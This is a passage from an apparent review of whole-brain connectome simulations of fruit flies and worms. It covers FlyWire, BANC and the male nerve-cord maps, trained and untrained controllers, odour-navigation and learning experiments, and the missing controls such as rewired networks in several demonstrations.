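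*The digital sphinx* describes a worm brain model built much like the 2024 fly brain model, with connection strengths based on synapse counts and signs (excitatory or inhibitory) based on neurotransmitters. The team did not train any of these values. Like most real worm neurons, the model's neurons gave graded responses instead of spiking.

The body's 148 sensors measured the angles of the legs and body and how fast they were changing. The team sent random mixtures of these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether each neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else. An artificial neural network then turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. The team trained only this network, using deep reinforcement learning, until the legs moved like those of real walking flies.

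The sphinx walked realistically, with well-coordinated legs. Its makers nevertheless called it "scientifically meaningless", because worms don't walk and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total. They argued that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm brain and worked equally well, because all the learning took place in the link to the legs.

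*The digital sphinx* did not test that claim, as its eLife reviewers noticed. One asked the team to replace the worm connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or a simpler system. Two others pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. The team attributes the worm neurons' rhythm to rhythmic signals from the stepping legs. No experiment in the paper distinguishes between these two explanations.

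The sphinx is most relevant to models with a trained link between brain and body, because training can turn many different patterns of activity into walking. Eon says people set its links by hand, which leaves far fewer numbers to adjust and so less room to compensate for a wrong brain. The sphinx therefore doesn't show that FlyWire's wiring was irrelevant to Eon's fly.

But setting the links by hand doesn't rule out the problem, because someone who adjusts firing rates and turning angles until the fly reaches the banana is also fitting the links to the desired behaviour. A proper control would keep all of Eon's chosen numbers, rewire the FlyWire network, and check whether the fly still found food, ate and groomed.

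### A trained controller with FlyWire inside it

Researchers at Tsinghua University made a comparison of this kind for a controller that did learn. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, built an artificial network from the neurons and connections in FlyWire's release 783 and trained it to move a simulated fly. For walking, it works like this:

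1. An encoder compresses 1,253 measurements, including joint angles, touch and vision, into 32 numbers. Every sensory neuron receives the same 32 numbers.
2. Signals pass along FlyWire's connections, weighted by synapse count and sign.
3. Each neuron updates its state, using a rule that all neurons share and some trained values of its own.
4. A decoder turns the states of the output neurons into 59 commands for the body.

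Training left the connections fixed and adjusted the encoder, the decoder, the shared rule and each neuron's own values. The network first learned to imitate an existing controller and then improved through reinforcement learning. The team trained other networks in the same way and measured how far each fly's body angle strayed from its target, in degrees:

| Network | Walking straight at 3 cm/s | Turning sharply at 3 cm/s |
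|---|---|---|
| FlyWire, with synapse counts and signs | 5.57 | 8.29 |
| FlyWire, all connections equal | 5.90 | 11.00 |
| Rewired FlyWire, all connections equal | 7.77 | 13.55 |
| Random network, all connections equal | 11.33 | 125.36 |
| Conventional neural network | 7.18 | 13.90 |

The rewired network kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections but changed its partners. Jin and colleagues emphasise the gap between the FlyWire network's error of 8.29 degrees and the rewired network's 13.55 degrees. The rewired network had no synapse counts or signs, so it is fairer to compare it with the FlyWire network that also lacked them, which had an error of 11.00 degrees. That is about a fifth lower than the rewired network's error, which is evidence that FlyWire's pattern of connections helps a network learn to walk.

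The result is weak evidence about how a fly walks. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, a choice that had made Shiu and colleagues' feeding model much worse. Many of the controller's connections therefore probably have the wrong sign, yet it walks well. Its taste neurons also receive the same information as the light-sensing cells of its eyes. The controller evidently learned to use the wiring despite these errors, but a fly may use it differently.

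### Two maps that include the nerve cord

Two connectomes published in 2026 cover the ventral nerve cord, which FlyWire lacks, as well as the brain. BANC ("Brain And Nerve Cord") comes from a female fly and appeared in *Nature* in June. The other maps the central nervous system of a male and appeared in *Cell* in September.

| | FlyWire | BANC | Male connectome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 139,255 | About 155,900 | 166,700 |
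| Nerve cord | No | Yes | Yes |
| Detected synapses with identified neurons at both ends | 41.9% | 18% | 40.1% |
| Lamina, the outermost layer of the optic lobe | Yes | No | No |

BANC contains about 12,800 neurons that lie wholly in the nerve cord. It also has roughly 800 motor neurons, compared with FlyWire's 106, and the team identified which of them drive the legs, wings, proboscis and many other parts of the body. A modeller can therefore follow a descending neuron from the brain through the neck to the motor neurons of a leg.

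Before dissecting its fly, the BANC team also recorded her turns in a Y-shaped maze for two hours. She turned right in 70% of 582 choices, which put her at the 97th percentile for handedness among 1,095 flies. Modellers could test whether a simulation built from BANC has the same preference.

*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* uses the new map to estimate how strongly each neuron influences every other. The strongest influences on motor neurons come from sensory neurons in the same part of the body, such as the throat or a leg. Longer connections join these local loops, and the regions for learning and navigation seem only to supervise them. If this is right, Eon's fly lacks many of the circuits that most directly control a real fly's movements.

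The influence estimates are based only on wiring and don't distinguish excitation from inhibition. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the neuroscientist Martha Bhattacharya cautioned that anatomy may not accurately predict behaviour, so the loops still need testing in living flies.

BANC's main weakness is that it loses many synapses. Its detector did well compared with human experts in 16 small samples, with an F1 score of 0.83. But only 23% of the detected receiving sites lie on identified neurons, about half of FlyWire's rate. The detector also misses many synapses of the Kenyon cells in the mushroom body. The published paper reports an average of 36.6 outgoing synapses per Kenyon cell, compared with about 200 in FAFB. The 2025 preprint reported 139 for BANC. The team has since released a set of synapses from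 a detector trained on more examples from BANC.

About 9,390 cells are missing too, because the sample lacks the lamina and the ocelli. Dissection also damaged both antennal nerves, including the touch-sensitive neurons that start antennal grooming. The male connectome has similar damage, and its antennal neurons are less complete than BANC's. FlyWire may therefore still be the better source of sensory neurons for simulating antennal grooming.

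Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) describe the male connectome in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Correcting it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system allows for unprecedented*. Researchers can now compare the sexes across the whole nervous system. The differences are concentrated in higher brain centres, while sensory and motor neurons are largely the same. A simple feeding circuit therefore should not depend much on which sex a modeller chooses.

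The choice of map affects the strength of a model's synapses. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that the male connectome has 125 million "synaptic connections". These are evidently single synapses, because a simulation of the same map has only 25.6 million connections between pairs of neurons. The male connectome therefore has about 750 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 390 in FlyWire. If modellers used the 2024 value of W_syn for both, an average neuron in the male network would receive nearly twice as much input.

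### Running BANC without training

In an October 2026 study, Minnick and colleagues applied the 2024 model's settings unchanged to the BANC map, simulating 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. The table sorts the 15 pathways they tested outside a body, each against a rewired network.

| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Met every criterion (7) | Sugar and bitter taste to MN9; two tests of visual neurons that detect approaching objects and excite the giant fibre; the steering neurons DNa02 and PFL3; the grooming neuron DNg12 |
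| Worked only partly or with an addition (4) | Giant fibre to a jump muscle; the steering neuron DNa01; DNp09, which makes flies walk or freeze; MDN, which makes them walk backward |
| Failed (4) | Sugar on the legs to MN9; the visual neurons LC4 (without help from another type), LC16 and LC10a |

DNg12 illustrates what the nerve cord adds. It triggers front-leg grooming in living flies, and in the model it made the front-leg motor neurons fire at 24.6 Hz while leaving those of the other legs almost silent.

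The giant fibre failed to make the jump muscle's motor neuron fire because the model lacks the fibre's gap junctions, and the fibre has only 13 chemical synapses with that neuron. When the team added a connection on each side to stand in for the gap junctions, the motor neuron fired. The team chose the strength of the added connections, so the test doesn't show how strong the real junctions are.

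Two of the seven successes, DNa02 and PFL3, are weaker than they look. They passed because they excited the leg motor neurons on their own side more than those on the other. But in the simulated body, stronger activity on one side makes the fly turn away from that side, whereas a living fly turns toward it. DNa02 acted in the right direction only with background activity.

The team also found that pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input synapses, and failed if they supplied 0.03% or less. This could help modellers guess where wiring alone will be enough, but a neuron in this model responds to the number of active synapses, not their share of its input. For MN9, 2% is about 46 synapses per cell, close to the 51 that would bring it to threshold at 100 Hz. For a neuron with only 500 input synapses, 2% would be 10, too few to bring it to threshold at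 that rate.

### Finding odours in a simulated body

Minnick and colleagues next connected the network to NeuroMechFly, the body Eon used. Every 50 ms, a program set the activity of the smell neurons and of the visual neurons that detect approaching objects. After the network ran, the firing of the leg motor neurons determined how far each leg moved, but NeuroMechFly's controller still produced the steps.

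Twenty simulated flies explored nine arenas with walls and a total of 32 odour sources. The table gives the average number of sources each version reached.

| Version | Sources reached, of 32 |
|---|---|
| Original wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Rewired network | 5.80 (18%) |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk | 2.20 (7%) |

The team also recorded the leg commands from successful runs and replayed them with the fly turned 30 degrees from its original direction. Without sensory feedback, the flies reached 2% of the sources. With the normal loop running, they reached 94% from the same rotated start. The simulated flies were therefore responding to their surroundings, not just repeating movements that had happened to work.

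Eon's demonstration lacked these controls, but the controls don't show that the connectome determines where to go, because a hand-written rule compares the odour on the left and right and sets the direction of the turn. The network supplies a single number, which determines whether the rule steers towards or away from the odour, and how strongly. This number is the spike count of the mushroom body output neurons that promote approach, minus the count of those that promote avoidance, on a fixed scale.

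In a separate arena with three sources, the team removed the mushroom body and replaced its output spike count with a constant close to the usual value. All 20 flies then reached every source. The same constant also rescued 17 of 20 flies with rewired brains. With the original wiring, the output neurons produced about 154 spikes per step in every run, so the mushroom body was in effect sending a nearly constant signal to approach.

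The rewired network failed mainly because its output neurons fired much less, at 7.5 spikes per step. The comparison shows that the real wiring carries strong activity from the smell neurons to the output of the mushroom body, but not that it determines a direction or identifies an attractive odour.

In a better test of steering, the team switched off every turning rule and activated single descending neurons. Each DNa01 neuron turned the fly toward its own side, as in living flies, by 116 degrees for the left neuron and 150 for the right. In rewired networks, either DNa01 neuron turned the fly left. Activating DNa02 on either side produced no clear turn. Eon's program uses the activity of both DNa01 and DNa02 to steer its fly.

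### Learning to avoid an odour

The team then let some of the mushroom body's output synapses weaken whenever the fly received a simulated punishment. Before training, all 20 flies reached the odour source. After six sessions pairing the odour with punishment, the flies turned away from the source and none reached it.

At first, punishment without the odour had almost the same effect as punishment with it, so this was not real learning about the odour. Most Kenyon cells kept firing without an odour, so their synapses weakened either way. After the team applied its manual correction to the smell pathway, flies avoided the source only if the punishment had come with the odour.

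The change in behaviour also depends on how the program reads the brain. When the team added up the spikes of all the output neurons, instead of subtracting avoidance from approach, and let all the Kenyon cells' synapses onto those neurons weaken, 19 of 20 trained flies still went to the source. Experiments on living flies support the subtraction, but the team chose it rather than deriving it from the connectome.

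### What errors in BANC may have changed

Minnick and colleagues used BANC's connection list almost unchanged. The list includes 156,311 connections from a neuron to itself, which account for 4% of all synapses. BANC's makers think most of these connections are mistakes and recommend removing them.

These false connections probably did little direct harm, because a neuron's signal to itself arrives 1.8 ms after it fires, and most of the model's neurons ignore input for 2.2 ms after firing. But BANC's makers suspect that the detector usually found the right receiving site and matched it to the wrong sender. If so, many of these synapses should have carried signals from other neurons, and removing them would not restore that missing input.

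The missing Kenyon cell synapses are a greater concern because the navigation and learning results depend on the mushroom body. Minnick and colleagues did not correct for them. With complete data, the Kenyon cells would probably have a much stronger effect on the output neurons, which could change the approach signal and how much training is needed to reverse it.

Some transmitter predictions are wrong as well. The two large APL neurons normally inhibit the Kenyon cells and keep most of them quiet, but the prediction program labelled both as excitatory. Correcting the labels reduced the share of Kenyon cells that responded to an odour from 68% to 42%, still far above the share in living flies. The network also includes 6,404 objects labelled as glia (support cells), air tubes or other non-neurons. They hold only 0.07% of the output synapses, so they probably made little difference.

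### Flies that play video games

The release of the male connectome prompted the wave of amateur demonstrations that Mineault reviewed in September. People posted videos of virtual flies playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running Doom, working in Minecraft and trading cryptocurrency.

The Beat Saber fly's movements depended only weakly on what it saw. Its maker said it had trained too heavily on one track and could not play others. It had probably memorised the movements for that track. Testing it on a new track, or on the same one with the picture switched off, would show how much it relied on vision.

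The projects that put a trained controller on top of the connectome have the same weakness as the sphinx. Others trained the connectome model itself, so its connection strengths may no longer match the synapse counts. To show that the wiring matters, researchers on either kind of project would need to train a rewired network for just as long and find that it did worse.

Viewers could easily misread such results, as a more technical project shows. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) ran the whole male connectome on a single reprogrammable chip, slightly faster than real time on average. Ye fed the network images of handwritten digits through 3,335 visual neurons, and a separate program identified 86.91% of the digits from the activity of 554 neurons.

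That program had learned from 50,000 labelled images, but the connectome itself was not trained. Ye used the digits to check that compressing the network to fit the chip did not change its answers, and did not compare the result with a shuffled connectome. A similarly simple program can identify roughly 90% of the digits directly from the pixels, so the score is not evidence that a fly's wiring is good at recognising them.
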